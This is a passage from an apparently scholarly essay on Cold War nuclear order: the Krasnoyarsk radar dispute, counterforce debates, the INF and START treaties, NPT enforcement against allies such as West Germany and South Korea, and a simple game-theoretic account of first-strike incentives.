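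The Soviet leadership held out for six years. In a memorandum of 21 November 1987 (National Security Archive, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*), six senior officials, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, complained that the Americans had built a new radar in Greenland and started another in England, both outside American territory. The Americans answered that they were modernising old stations. The Soviet complaint had some merit, since the new radars resembled ones that could guide interceptors. The officials suggested that both countries mothball the disputed sites. As a last resort, they were willing to dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries agreed not to withdraw from the treaty for ten years.

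Moscow made that last offer in public the following July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. In private it had already conceded more. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records a Soviet official admitting that the radar was in the wrong place and suggesting baffles to narrow its beam, which the Americans could inspect, but Washington wanted the radar gone. On 31 August 1988 a joint review of the treaty ended without agreement. In a statement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1988), the United States complained of more than five years of fruitless requests, in the commission and elsewhere. It declared that new arms agreements would be "impossible" while the radar stood, and it considered declaring a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to abandon the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times'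 *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

The Soviets tried once more to save the building. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Shevardnadze proposes turning it into an international space centre and says it would be a pity to tear it down. American officials were ready to help him save face. One option in the Office of the Historian's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* was a joint statement that would express satisfaction with the ABM Treaty without making a commitment to it.

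In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, promised President Bush that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", had been an open violation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Demolition had begun by May 1990, and the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported that it was meant to clear the way for a treaty on long-range weapons.

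Nobody enforced the rule in Hobbes's sense. The Soviet Union broke it to save money, and the commission failed to resolve the matter in five years of complaints. But the United States withheld something Gorbachev wanted until he complied. This kind of pressure works only as long as the violator wants what is being withheld.

Krepon notes that the radar's military value was limited, because either side could have destroyed such a large, fixed installation quickly in a war. The rule still mattered, because it made the radar a treaty violation rather than one more Soviet installation for the Americans to worry about. Even Americans who favoured arms control therefore called for its removal, and Soviet planners had felt they needed a cover story before they started building.

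### The competition the treaties left alone

The 1972 deal limited launchers but not warheads. By then the United States had begun to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, a technique known as MIRV, and the Soviet Union followed a few years later. Replacing 500 single-warhead missiles with 500 that carried three each would add 1,000 warheads without adding a launcher. The Federation of American Scientists (1987) counted 2,515 long-range Soviet launchers and 11,303 warheads for them by December 1987. According to the preamble to the ABM Treaty, limiting defences would help to curb the race in offensive weapons. The limits may have removed one reason to build more, but the arsenals still grew.

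Accuracy improved too, which matters for counterforce, the targeting of the other side's weapons. Cities are large enough to hit without much accuracy, but a missile in a concrete silo can survive a near miss. A country that can destroy enough silos, submarines and bombers may hope to escape retaliation. *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg 1985) shows from declassified files that American war plans had been essentially counterforce since the early 1950s. American commanders intended to strike first if they saw an attack coming, and Soviet doctrine called for the same at least until the late 1960s.

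The political scientist Brendan Green thinks that arms control was part of this competition. *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), his study of American policy from 1969 to 1979, draws on thousands of declassified documents. Green argues that the two sides' second-strike forces were less secure than they looked, so American leaders had reasons to keep racing. He is disputing the theory of the nuclear revolution, developed by scholars such as Kenneth Waltz, Robert Jervis and Charles Glaser, which holds that once both rivals have secure second-strike forces, extra weapons are pointless and the race should wind down. The United States was better at technology and the Soviet Union at producing large numbers, so limiting the number of weapons but not their quality suited Washington very well.

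Several scholars debate the book with Green in *Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021). The evidence discussed there includes a remark by James Schlesinger, the American defense secretary, to his British counterpart that cruise missiles were attractive partly because they made treaties harder to verify. It also includes the failure to ban MIRV in 1972, which kept the American lead in that technology out of the treaty. Glaser attributes the failure largely to the armed services, whose support the Senate would want before it approved a treaty. Green concludes from the documents that Nixon's advisers objected to the pause in testing that a ban would have required, because they feared that Congress would never let them resume, even if the Soviets cheated.

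It is less clear how far all this endangered the Soviet deterrent. A former intelligence official told Green and a colleague that in the 1970s the United States could have destroyed every deployed Soviet missile submarine "on a signal". In a 1976 assessment, the State Department expected a planned American missile, the M-X, to let a first strike destroy nearly 90 per cent of Soviet strategic warheads by the mid-1980s. A tenth of the warheads the Soviet Union had in 1987 would still have been about 1,130, enough to destroy every large American city several times over. Glaser argues that, in general, a partial advantage is of little use in a crisis when the other side can retaliate on anything like this scale. Green answers that the advantage was still useful in peacetime because it reassured allies and made Moscow spend money on protecting its forces. He also suspects that great powers would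 accept far more deaths than his critics assume.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, counterforce scholars whom readers often group with Green, partly disagree with him about this period. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), they argue that a disarming strike by either superpower became impossible by the mid-1960s and became plausible again only after the Cold War. A policy brief on their work, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, puts the chance that one American submarine warhead would destroy a hardened silo at about 9 per cent in 1985 and about 90 per cent by 2017. At 9 per cent, a 90 per cent chance of destroying a single silo would take about 25 warheads, if each shot is independent. The Soviet Union had 1,392 land-based launchers in 1987, so attacking all of them at those odds would have taken some 35,000 warheads, more than the United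 States ever owned. American land-based missiles were more accurate, but Leitenberg calculated that they carried too few warheads to aim two at every Soviet launcher. He concluded that most of the American advantage had disappeared after the mid-1970s, as the Soviets added warheads and hardened their silos.

Leitenberg wrote in 1985 and concentrated on silos, while much of Green's case rests on submarines and on secrets revealed later. Most likely, the Soviet deterrent was never close to useless, but Soviet planners had good reason to worry about its future. Glaser, a defender of the older theory, concedes this much. Other defenders are less impressed by Green's case, and Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, accuses Green of attacking a straw man.

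Green's history damages the case that the treaties amounted to a partial world government, because the superpowers accepted limits on the weapons they cared less about and competed in the rest. There is also some doubt about how well leaders controlled their own armed forces, and a treaty can restrain those forces only as far as their government can. In 1974 the White House ordered war planners to prepare options that would spare Soviet cities at first. Scott Sagan recounts, in Mahnken's *Book Review Roundtable*, that officials discovered only in the 1980s that the planning staff had defined "city" so that all of those cities would have been destroyed anyway.

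### Gorbachev and the inspectors

The treaties at the end of the period went further. In the INF Treaty of December 1987, Gorbachev and President Reagan agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846. For the first time each side let the other's inspectors watch missiles being destroyed, visit bases at short notice and station themselves outside a missile factory. The governments still kept the nuclear part of each warhead, which the treaty let them remove before they destroyed the missile.

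START I, which Gorbachev and Bush signed in July 1991, limited each side to 1,600 long-range launchers and 6,000 warheads. It came into force in December 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The 1990 figures in the table below are those the two governments declared for the treaty. The later figures come from the U.S. Department of State's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2005) and, for American warheads, from Johnston's *Strategic Nuclear Forces of the World, March 2008*.

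| Long-range forces | United States | Soviet Union, later Russia | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962, before the test ban | 1,600 launchers, over 6,000 warheads | 296 launchers, about 300 warheads | Portland State University |
| 1972, SALT ceilings (missiles only) | 1,710 launchers, no limit on warheads | 2,358 launchers, no limit on warheads | NATO |
| 1990, before START I | 2,246 launchers, 10,563 warheads | 2,500 launchers, 10,271 warheads | Treaty declarations |
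| After the START I cuts | 1,225 launchers (2005), 6,380 warheads (2000) | 981 launchers, 4,732 warheads (2005) | U.S. Department of State; Johnston |

The American warhead figure for 2000 is above the treaty limit because START counted some bombers as carrying a single warhead when they could carry many.

The strategist Colin Gray thought treaties like these prove very little. In *House of Cards* (1992), he argued that arms control works only when it is unnecessary. States need it when they are hostile enough to fight, but they will not agree to anything that matters until they are friendly enough not to need it. START I fits his argument almost perfectly, since its cuts took effect after the rivalry had ended. The launcher ceilings of 1972 fit it too, because the rivals were still hostile and gave up little that mattered to them.

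The INF Treaty is harder for him to explain. When Gorbachev signed it, Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan and the Berlin Wall would stand for nearly two more years. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote that Gorbachev made sudden compromises without consulting his experts, and that the Soviet military often saw these as one-sided concessions. The SS-20 missiles that the Soviet Union destroyed in Asia had been part of its defence against China, which gave up nothing in return.

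One reason Gorbachev accepted unequal terms was that he thought security between the Soviet Union and the United States could only be mutual. As he told a Communist Party congress in 1986, one country could not become safer by frightening the other. On this view, a missile that alarms the enemy makes its owner less safe. People who credit arms control with helping to end the Cold War argue that the treaties let the other side check whether the Soviet Union was acting on this idea. A government that lets foreign officers live outside its missile factory gives them better evidence of peaceful intentions than a speech does. In Moscow in May 1988, Reagan said that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era.

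The end of the Cold War has strong rival explanations that don't depend on treaties. Freedman, in *The Interplay Between the International System and the Global Nuclear Order*, attributes it to the collapse of communism in Europe, where people could see that the West was freer and richer. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, writing about Green's book, suggests that the arms race turned a political contest into an economic one, in which the richer side had the advantage. Both explain why the Soviet Union was in trouble better than they explain why it retreated so peacefully. The treaties probably helped keep the retreat peaceful, because a Soviet leader who expected an attack would have found it much harder to let Eastern Europe go. It is hard to say how much Soviet leaders were reassured by the treaties and how much by the thousands of warheads that still protected their country from invasion.

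### Whether the rules held against interest

A rule can bind a government against its interest even if the government obeys to avoid the consequences of breaking it, just as people obey laws to avoid fines. The test is whether the government gave up something it would otherwise have done. By this standard, the superpowers' rules were weak but had some force. Krasnoyarsk is the best Soviet example, and the Reagan administration provides two American ones.

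In March 1983 Reagan announced that he wanted a defence against ballistic missiles, partly in space, which the ABM Treaty forbade. In 1985 his officials announced a new reading of the treaty that would have let them test space-based weapons using new technologies. Senators who had studied the negotiating record objected, Congress refused to pay for tests that broke the traditional reading, and the administration stayed within it. The technology was nowhere near ready, so the treaty did not stop an actual shield, but it did prevent tests the government wanted to carry out. The pressure came mostly from Congress, which could use the treaty against the president. The Soviet Union had no comparable body, which may be one reason nobody in Moscow stopped the radar.

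The limits in the second SALT agreement fared worse. President Carter and Brezhnev signed it in 1979, but the Senate never approved it. Reagan had called the agreement fatally flawed, yet his government kept within its main limits for more than five years and dismantled a missile submarine in 1985 to do so. In November 1986 the United States put cruise missiles on one more bomber than the agreement allowed. The Soviet Union protested but said it would keep observing the agreement for the time being. A year later Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington.

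## 1954 to 2004: control over everyone else

The United States and the Soviet Union had to bargain with each other over nuclear weapons. They had more power over many other countries, because they stationed troops there, sold them reactor fuel and promised to defend them. In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy told reporters he feared there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There are nine today. People who call the nuclear order a partial government give the two superpowers much of the credit for keeping the bomb from weaker countries.

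Kennedy's forecast is poor evidence by itself, because he was arguing for a test ban and had a reason to describe a frightening alternative. But American intelligence was nearly as gloomy. It warned in the mid-1960s that as many as 15 countries had incentives to build nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). Some of those countries may never have come close to acting on those incentives, so we have to examine each case to determine whether anyone stopped them.

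### Protection and custody

Extended deterrence is a nuclear power's promise to defend an ally with its own nuclear weapons. The United States made this promise to its NATO allies, Japan, South Korea and others. An ally has less need for its own bomb if it believes the promise. But keeping the promise could expose American cities to nuclear retaliation, and some people wondered whether the United States would sacrifice New York for Hamburg.

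American troops made the promise easier to believe, since a Soviet attack would kill Americans on the first day. American warheads helped too. Under a NATO scheme that began in the late 1950s, West German forces had the aircraft and missiles to deliver nuclear weapons and trained to use them, while Americans kept custody of the warheads and would release them only in war. But the historian Leopoldo Nuti recounts in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017) that a congressional committee inspected the bases in 1960 and found American control over some of the weapons dangerously weak. In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for the warheads in Europe.

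The Soviet Union kept a tighter hold on its allies. Soviet troops guarded the warheads that Warsaw Pact armies would have used, and Moscow took back spent reactor fuel, from which a country can extract plutonium. It also invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. By Lanoszka's count in *Atomic Assurance* (2018), five of fourteen NATO allies had at least considered getting nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only one of seven Warsaw Pact members, Romania, had done so.

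The political scientist David Lake tried to measure relationships like these in *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009). He treats authority between states as a bargain in which the dominant state provides order and the others accept some of its commands as legitimate. Because nobody can observe authority directly, Lake uses indirect measures. For security, he counts the American troops in a country relative to its population, and the country's alliances with states outside the American network. A large garrison and no independent alliances indicate a steep hierarchy. For economics, he uses exchange-rate policy and dependence on American trade. He found that countries lower in the hierarchy spent a smaller share of their income on defence and were more likely to join American wars.

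Lake's scale measures who depended on whom, but not whether a government gave up a bomb it wanted. American intentions also don't fit an empire very well. *Stuck Onshore* (2024) argues that in the first decade of the Cold War, successive American governments hoped to build up France and West Germany so that American troops could leave Western Europe, but failed. Still, a protector that wants to leave can credibly threaten to do so.

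### West Germany

West Germany faced Soviet forces across its border, and it had the money and scientists to build a bomb. American atomic weapons arrived there without much consultation. According to a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, the US government decided before the occupation ended in 1955 to bring in the weapons under its rights as an "Occupying Power", and asked its ambassador to inform Chancellor Konrad Adenauer at an appropriate time.

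In 1954 Adenauer promised that West Germany would not produce nuclear weapons on its soil, and the Western allies let it rearm and join NATO. The promise did not rule out buying a bomb or working on one jointly in another country.

The Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question* recounts that President Eisenhower did not object to a German bomb, on the grounds of "one main enemy at a time". Kennedy objected strongly, and in November 1961 he asked Adenauer whether he was still committed to the 1954 promise, according to the National Security Archive. In September 1962 he told the British defence minister, Peter Thorneycroft, that if West Germany began a weapons programme, the United States would have to reconsider keeping forces in Europe and might have to "haul out".

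*Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy 2015) uses West German policy from 1954 to 1969 to test a theory of how a protector can stop an ally from building a bomb. Gerzhoy thinks an ally in a dangerous place will want a bomb even if it has a promise of protection, because no promise is certain to last. The usual view is that the promise is enough. In his theory, the protector has to threaten to abandon the ally if it builds a bomb and assure it of continued protection if it doesn't. Whether this works depends on how badly the ally needs the protector's army. The theory helps explain why 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection, a count that Nicholas Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, takes from Gerzhoy's article.

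Miller finds the German case convincing, but American files from the time give some reason for caution. In July 1962 the US embassy in Bonn reported no deliberate intention to start a programme, though some leaders had the possibility "at back of their minds". An intelligence estimate in June 1963 also found no sign of plans for one. The West German defence minister assured Kennedy in February 1963 that his country would not go on nuclear "adventures", but Kennedy told his officials that he still had doubts. Kennedy made the remark about hauling out to a British minister, so it is better evidence of what he was prepared to do than of what he told the Germans. American pressure probably closed off an option that some German leaders wanted to keep, but there is much less evidence that it stopped West Germany from building a bomb.

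Kennedy also offered West Germany a share in a Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several countries. West Germans would have helped to run it but could not have fired the missiles alone. The Soviets hated the idea, and one of their diplomats, Georgi Kornienko, warned that it would expose West Germany to "the nuclear disease". Most European governments opposed it too, and by late 1965 it had little chance of going ahead. Miller notes that losing it seems to have renewed West Germany's interest in nuclear weapons, so troops and promises alone may not have been enough to reassure the Germans.

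In late 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a preliminary draft of a non-proliferation treaty before Washington had shown it to its NATO allies. The Germans resented this, but Washington then consulted them at length. Malin (1967), in *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany*, a background paper for President Johnson's trip to Adenauer's funeral, reported that most of the later changes to the draft were direct responses to German requests. Johnson joked that the Germans had practically written the treaty. West Germany still did not sign it in 1968. Payne (2026), in *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?*, recounts that Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister, feared it would leave Germany "boxed in". Willy Brandt, the foreign minister, supported the treaty and signed it after the September 1969 election made him chancellor.

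West Germany edited the treaty for two years and then waited for an election, so it was not merely taking orders. But Washington and Moscow had decided that there would be a treaty and that it would leave West Germany without a bomb.

### Two classes of state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anybody, and the other parties promise not to receive or make them. All of them promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline.

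The treaty's drafters were careful not to interfere with the alliances. Under the American interpretation that Malin set out, the United States could keep warheads in allied countries because it did not hand over control of them "unless and until a decision were made to go to war". The United States held that the treaty would no longer apply at that point.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that the non-nuclear states keep their promise. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declaration with the plant's books, take measurements, and use seals and cameras to check that nothing goes missing. This is close to the system of national plants and visiting inspectors that the American consultants had rejected in 1946. It applies only to the weaker states, since the five with bombs face no compulsory inspection.

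The treaty has an exit clause like the one in the ABM Treaty, with three months' notice instead of six. Before anyone had signed, a State Department analyst pointed out that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", building everything it needed for a bomb except the bomb itself, and then withdraw. The IAEA can report violators to the UN Security Council but cannot punish them. Kaplow (2015) observes that the state doing the punishing therefore nearly always decides whether to enforce the treaty.

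Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, models the arrangement as a cartel buying restraint from everyone else. Suppose two neighbours are rivals. If one alone has the bomb, it gains influence worth *z* and the other loses *z*. Building the bomb costs *c*. The cartel offers a reward *a* for joining the treaty and imposes a penalty *d* for staying out. A country whose rival has no bomb gets *a* if it joins and keeps its word, and *z* − *c* − *d* if it refuses and builds. It will join if

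*a* ≥ *z* − *c* − *d*.

If the rival is building a bomb, joining is worth *a* − *z* and refusing is worth −*c* − *d*, which gives the same condition. If a bomb costs 2 and the penalty is 1, a country in a mild rivalry (*z* = 4) will join for a reward of 1, while a country in a bitter one (*z* = 10) needs 7.

Offering every country 7 would be wasteful, so the cartel offers a small reward to everybody in the treaty, makes private deals with countries that need more, and punishes those that would need too large a reward. The real pattern looks much like this. Mexico, Peru and Senegal joined quickly, mainly to get American fuel for research reactors. American allies got security guarantees. Israel, India and Pakistan stayed out. Verdier also finds a statistical relationship between how burdensome compliance was for a country, the offers and threats it received, and its decision to join.

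Other countries objected to the inequality, a problem for the cartel that the model leaves out. Italian officials complained of "second-class status", and Brazil considered the treaty an affront to its sovereignty. The Australian prime minister did not want to give up the nuclear option for 25 years without knowing how his region would develop. All three countries eventually joined, though Brazil took thirty years.

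### South Korea

In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two divisions from South Korea. President Park Chung-hee's government began looking into nuclear weapons and arranged to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium from spent fuel. Between 1974 and 1976 Washington tried to stop this by threatening to end deliveries of fuel and equipment for an American reactor under construction in South Korea, and by promising to keep its troops there. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and cancelled the French plant the next year.

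The United States prevented a deal that both buyer and seller had wanted, and few cases look more like a command. But this did not settle the matter. During his 1976 election campaign, Jimmy Carter called for withdrawing all American ground troops from South Korea. Lanoszka describes a meeting in Seoul in mid-1977 where a nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States extend to South Korea the same "nuclear umbrella" it gave Japan. The ambassador was baffled, because South Korea already had a treaty with the United States and American nuclear weapons on its soil. The Koreans were evidently paying more attention to the troops than to the nuclear weapons. Carter eventually dropped the withdrawal, but South Korean violations of the inspection rules continued into the early 1980s.

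Lanoszka uses the South Korean case against Gerzhoy. If an ally wants a bomb because it fears abandonment, a threat to abandon it should make it want the bomb more. He thinks economic and technological pressure works better than military threats, and that preventing an ally's interest in nuclear weapons is easier than ending it later. Gerzhoy would answer that the threat comes with an assurance. The United States used both reactor fuel and troops in South Korea, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. The case does support Lanoszka's warning against giving American coercion too much credit, since South Korea's programme was at an early stage and an easy target.

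Taiwan went through much the same thing in 1976. Countries often keep the same goals after obeying an order, and it happened again in 1988, when a senior nuclear official defected to the United States and Washington made Taiwan shut down its research reactor.

### The shafts in the Kalahari

On 6 August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert, and asked for help in stopping it. American intelligence soon confirmed that there was a test site, where South Africa had drilled two deep shafts. The superpowers were backing opposite sides in Angola's civil war, but Moscow needed help because it had no influence in Pretoria, while the United States, Britain, France and West Germany had some. The French foreign minister warned of grave consequences, and France could have stopped building South Africa's first nuclear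 power station. On 23 August President Carter announced that South Africa had promised not to test.

Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that the system worked because the superpowers cooperated in this way. They combine a game-theoretic model with archives and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join the NPT or broke its rules. A superpower acting alone would have to do all the enforcement itself, and its rival could win over the friends it offended. If both enforce the rules, the target cannot turn to the other for support. Coercing every country would be too much even for two superpowers, so the arrangement also needs most countries to comply willingly. Coe and Vaynman conclude that it substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. Gheorghe (2019) reaches a similar view in *Proliferation and the Logic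 of the Nuclear Market*, arguing that competition among sellers of nuclear technology would have opened a route to the bomb if the United States and the Soviet Union had not blocked it.

Coe and Vaynman explain the superpowers' cooperation by the bad experiences each had with a newly nuclear ally, France for the Americans and China for the Soviets. Nuti thinks instead that the Soviet Union cared mainly about Germany, and that the United States changed course when Soviet missiles could reach American cities, because sharing weapons with allies then became too risky. The timing favours Nuti, at least on the American side, since the United States was sharing weapons with its allies in the late 1950s and gave this up as its own vulnerability grew. If he is right, the superpowers' rule over other countries came partly from their fear of each other.

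The Kalahari case also shows how much their cooperation could achieve. South Africa abandoned the test but continued the programme, and by the end of the 1980s it had secretly built six bombs. It dismantled them around 1990, as Cuban troops were leaving Angola and white rule was ending, and joined the NPT in 1991.

### The countries that got the bomb anyway

Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, argues that from the start of the nuclear age the United States worked to slow, halt or reverse the spread of nuclear weapons to friends as well as enemies. Its tools ranged from treaties and security guarantees to sanctions and preventive military action. Gavin draws on archives and many recent histories to argue that this was a grand strategy in its own right, alongside containing communism and opening up world trade. In *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age* (2019), he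 adds that newer research has undermined the view of the NPT as a "grand bargain" between equals. Julia Macdonald, a reviewer, wonders what policy would not count as inhibition, since the list includes even putting nuclear weapons in allied countries. The failures to stop proliferation are a better test, because they show what Washington prioritized when its goals conflicted.

France tested a bomb in 1960, while it belonged to NATO's military command and had American bases on its soil. It left the command in 1966. Badalassi and Gloriant argue that the independence the French saw in their bomb was partly an illusion, but no superpower managed to take the bomb away. China had been the Soviet Union's most important ally and built its programme with Soviet help. Moscow cut off that help in 1959, but China tested a bomb in October 1964. The NPT then gave both countries the privileged legal status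 of nuclear-weapon states, although neither joined until 1992.

Israel and Pakistan depended on American weapons and money, so Washington could put pressure on them. By most accounts, President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding in 1969 that Israel would neither test nor announce its weapons, and the United States stopped pressing it to join the NPT. Washington was selling Israel F-4 fighters at the time but did not make the sale depend on joining. Pakistan became essential to the Americans after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

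India belonged to neither alliance. With China and Pakistan on India's borders, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi refused to give up the option of a bomb. India tested a device in 1974 and several more in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. American sanctions on the two countries were mostly gone by the end of 2001. North Korea, an ally of both Moscow and Beijing, joined the NPT in 1985 and quarrelled with the inspectors in the early 1990s. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, roughly the course that the State Department's analyst had worried about in 1968.

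A protector could usually stop an ally from building nuclear weapons if the ally badly needed its protection and stopping it was the protector's main concern. France and China could manage without their protectors, and the United States had other priorities with Israel and Pakistan. The pattern is plausible but hard to test, because anyone judging how much the United States cared about stopping an ally already knows how the case turned out.

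### Orders from the Security Council

The UN Security Council can issue orders that bind every state, and the five countries with a veto are the same five the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons. Two of the Council's resolutions went further than the treaty.

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted inspections, but after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had been secretly enriching uranium for a bomb, partly at a site where they had visited other buildings. In Resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms in April 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to hand all its bomb-usable nuclear material to the IAEA and to let inspectors destroy or remove the equipment. Sanctions would continue in the meantime. By early 1994 the IAEA had shipped the last of the highly enriched uranium out of the country. The Council had imposed on Iraq something close to the system of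 international custody, free access and punishment that Baruch proposed for all countries in 1946.

In April 2004, shortly after Pakistan's leading weapons scientist, A. Q. Khan, confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad, the Security Council passed Resolution 1540. It ordered all states to pass and enforce laws that would keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from private groups, and to control their exports and borders. This was close to legislation for the whole world, and it bound India, Israel and Pakistan, which had never signed the NPT. Enforcement was weak, because the committee the Council set up could collect reports but had no power to punish, and any of the five permanent members could veto action against itself.

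The resolution on Iraq also had a worse aftermath. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded the country, saying that it had failed to disarm. The Council had refused to authorise the invasion, and the invaders found no nuclear weapons programme.

### Domination or consent

Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka (2013), in *The Nonproliferation Complex*, see all this as a system that keeps the strong on top. A country with a bomb mostly doesn't have to worry about American threats, so the NPT preserves the power of those who already have nuclear weapons. Its promise of disarmament makes the inequality look temporary. Craig and Ruzicka's best evidence is from 1995, when the treaty was due to expire unless its members extended it. The end of the Cold War had removed the nuclear powers' best excuse for keeping their weapons. The non-nuclear states could have refused to renew the treaty, or renewed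 it for a few years and asked for progress on disarmament. Instead, they extended it indefinitely, without a vote. Canada led the public campaign for extension, while the great powers pressured other governments in private.

Craig and Ruzicka also blame the regime for supplying a permanent excuse for war. The NPT lets countries build civilian nuclear plants, and some of these bring them closer to a bomb, so a government that wants a war can always find something suspicious. They concede that Washington and London had other motives for invading Iraq. They note that hardly anyone in either capital wanted to do anything serious about North Korea, which did get the bomb.

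Egeland (2021) argues in *The Ideology of Nuclear Order* that the problem lies in how officials and experts think. In Egeland's account, American security experts settled around 1960 on a middle way between nuclear anarchy and world government that combined deterrence, cautious arms control and protection for allies. They presented it as the practical choice, and anyone who wanted faster disarmament began to look naive. Egeland argues that the goal of a world without nuclear weapons helps keep the weapons in place, because it justifies endless small steps that never lead to disarmament. Egeland also points out that the five legal nuclear powers had all been empires, while many of the places that supplied their uranium or suffered from their tests were colonies.

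The political scientist Joseph Nye defended this inequality in the 1980s. As Craig and Ruzicka summarise him, unequal possession was acceptable if the nuclear powers kept their weapons for self-defence, took special care not to use them, respected other states' independence and worked to reduce their reliance on nuclear weapons. The alternative was that more countries would have the bomb and nuclear war would be more likely. This is a reasonable argument for obeying a trustee, but it is less reassuring when nobody can remove the trustee for breaking the conditions.

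A different reply is that most countries were never forced. The political scientist Etel Solingen argues that leaders' concern with their political survival at home may have shaped nuclear decisions more than outside constraints did. Egeland reports that in the 1970s many experts expected a wave of new nuclear powers if the old ones did not disarm. The old ones kept their weapons and the wave never came, which also supports this reply. If most countries had stayed non-nuclear only in exchange for disarmament, many more of them should have left the NPT by now.

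But the willing and unwilling cases are hard to separate. In 1963 the Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the Americans that Sweden could build a bomb fairly quickly. He said it had no desire to, but that this would depend on whether West Germany got one. Nobody coerced Sweden, which belonged to no alliance. It could hold back partly because the superpowers were working to keep the bomb from the Germans. A little coercion may have made a lot of consent possible, as Coe and Vaynman's model also implies. Craig and Ruzicka would add that such consent lasts only while countries feel safe, which is probably true.

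### Whether several rivals can be a government

Hobbes thought the sovereign could be an assembly or a single person, but that dividing its powers among rivals would destroy them. Control over weaker countries' nuclear programs was divided between two enemies, the United States and the Soviet Union, which each protected their allies, and a Security Council with five vetoes. A weaker country faced something very like a sovereign when these powers agreed, as they did over South Africa in 1977 and Iraq in 1991, but it could often build nuclear weapons when they disagreed or had other priorities, as Pakistan and North Korea did.

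Divisions among the rulers may not matter to the country being ruled. South Korea gave up a plant it wanted on the orders of one protector, and Iraq surrendered its uranium to international custody. These governments had to follow rules that went against their interests, and that deserves to be called partial government, though a poor kind, since the rulers exempted themselves and made exceptions for friends. People who deny that it was government at all are usually thinking of the relationship between the superpowers, to which the description doesn't apply.

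The hierarchy helps to explain why nine countries have nuclear weapons rather than twenty, and fewer nuclear powers probably meant fewer chances of nuclear war. But it cannot explain why the United States and the Soviet Union, which between them had nearly all the world's warheads, never attacked each other. Neither could withdraw the other's protection, cut off its reactor fuel or send inspectors into its plants without permission.

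## The 1970s and 1980s: the case that fear kept the peace without government

For more than forty years the United States and the Soviet Union could have destroyed each other, and no higher authority could forbid it. Anyone who calls the nuclear order anarchic has to explain why neither attacked. By the 1980s a number of scholars, most of them American, had argued that each government held back because it feared retaliation. Others thought that fear had mattered less, or that both countries had been lucky.

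### When striking first pays

In this example, two hostile states, A and B, both have nuclear missiles. In a crisis, each has to choose between waiting and striking first. In the table below, 0 means that nothing happens and −100 means that the country is destroyed. The numbers are invented, but only their order and rough size matter.

| What the two states do | Forces that a first strike can destroy | Second-strike forces |
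|---|---|---|
| Both wait | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |
| A strikes, B waits | A −10, B −100 | A −100, B −100 |
| B strikes, A waits | A −100, B −10 | A −100, B −100 |
| Both strike | A −60, B −60 | A −100, B −100 |

In the middle column, a surprise attack destroys nearly all the other side's missiles on the ground, so the attacker loses only 10. If both strike at once, each destroys part of the other's force and both lose 60. Both states do best if both wait. But if B is about to strike, A loses 100 by waiting and only 60 by striking.

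Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will strike. A loses an average of 100*p* by waiting and 10 + 50*p* by striking, so waiting is better only if *p* is below 20 per cent. If A puts the chance of an attack at 25 per cent, it should strike, and B can work this out too, which gives B a reason to strike sooner. Two states that both prefer peace can frighten each other into war, much as people do in Hobbes's state of nature. Kenneth Waltz (1981) likewise argues in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that when both forces are vulnerable, each government has a strong incentive to attack, if only for fear that the other will.

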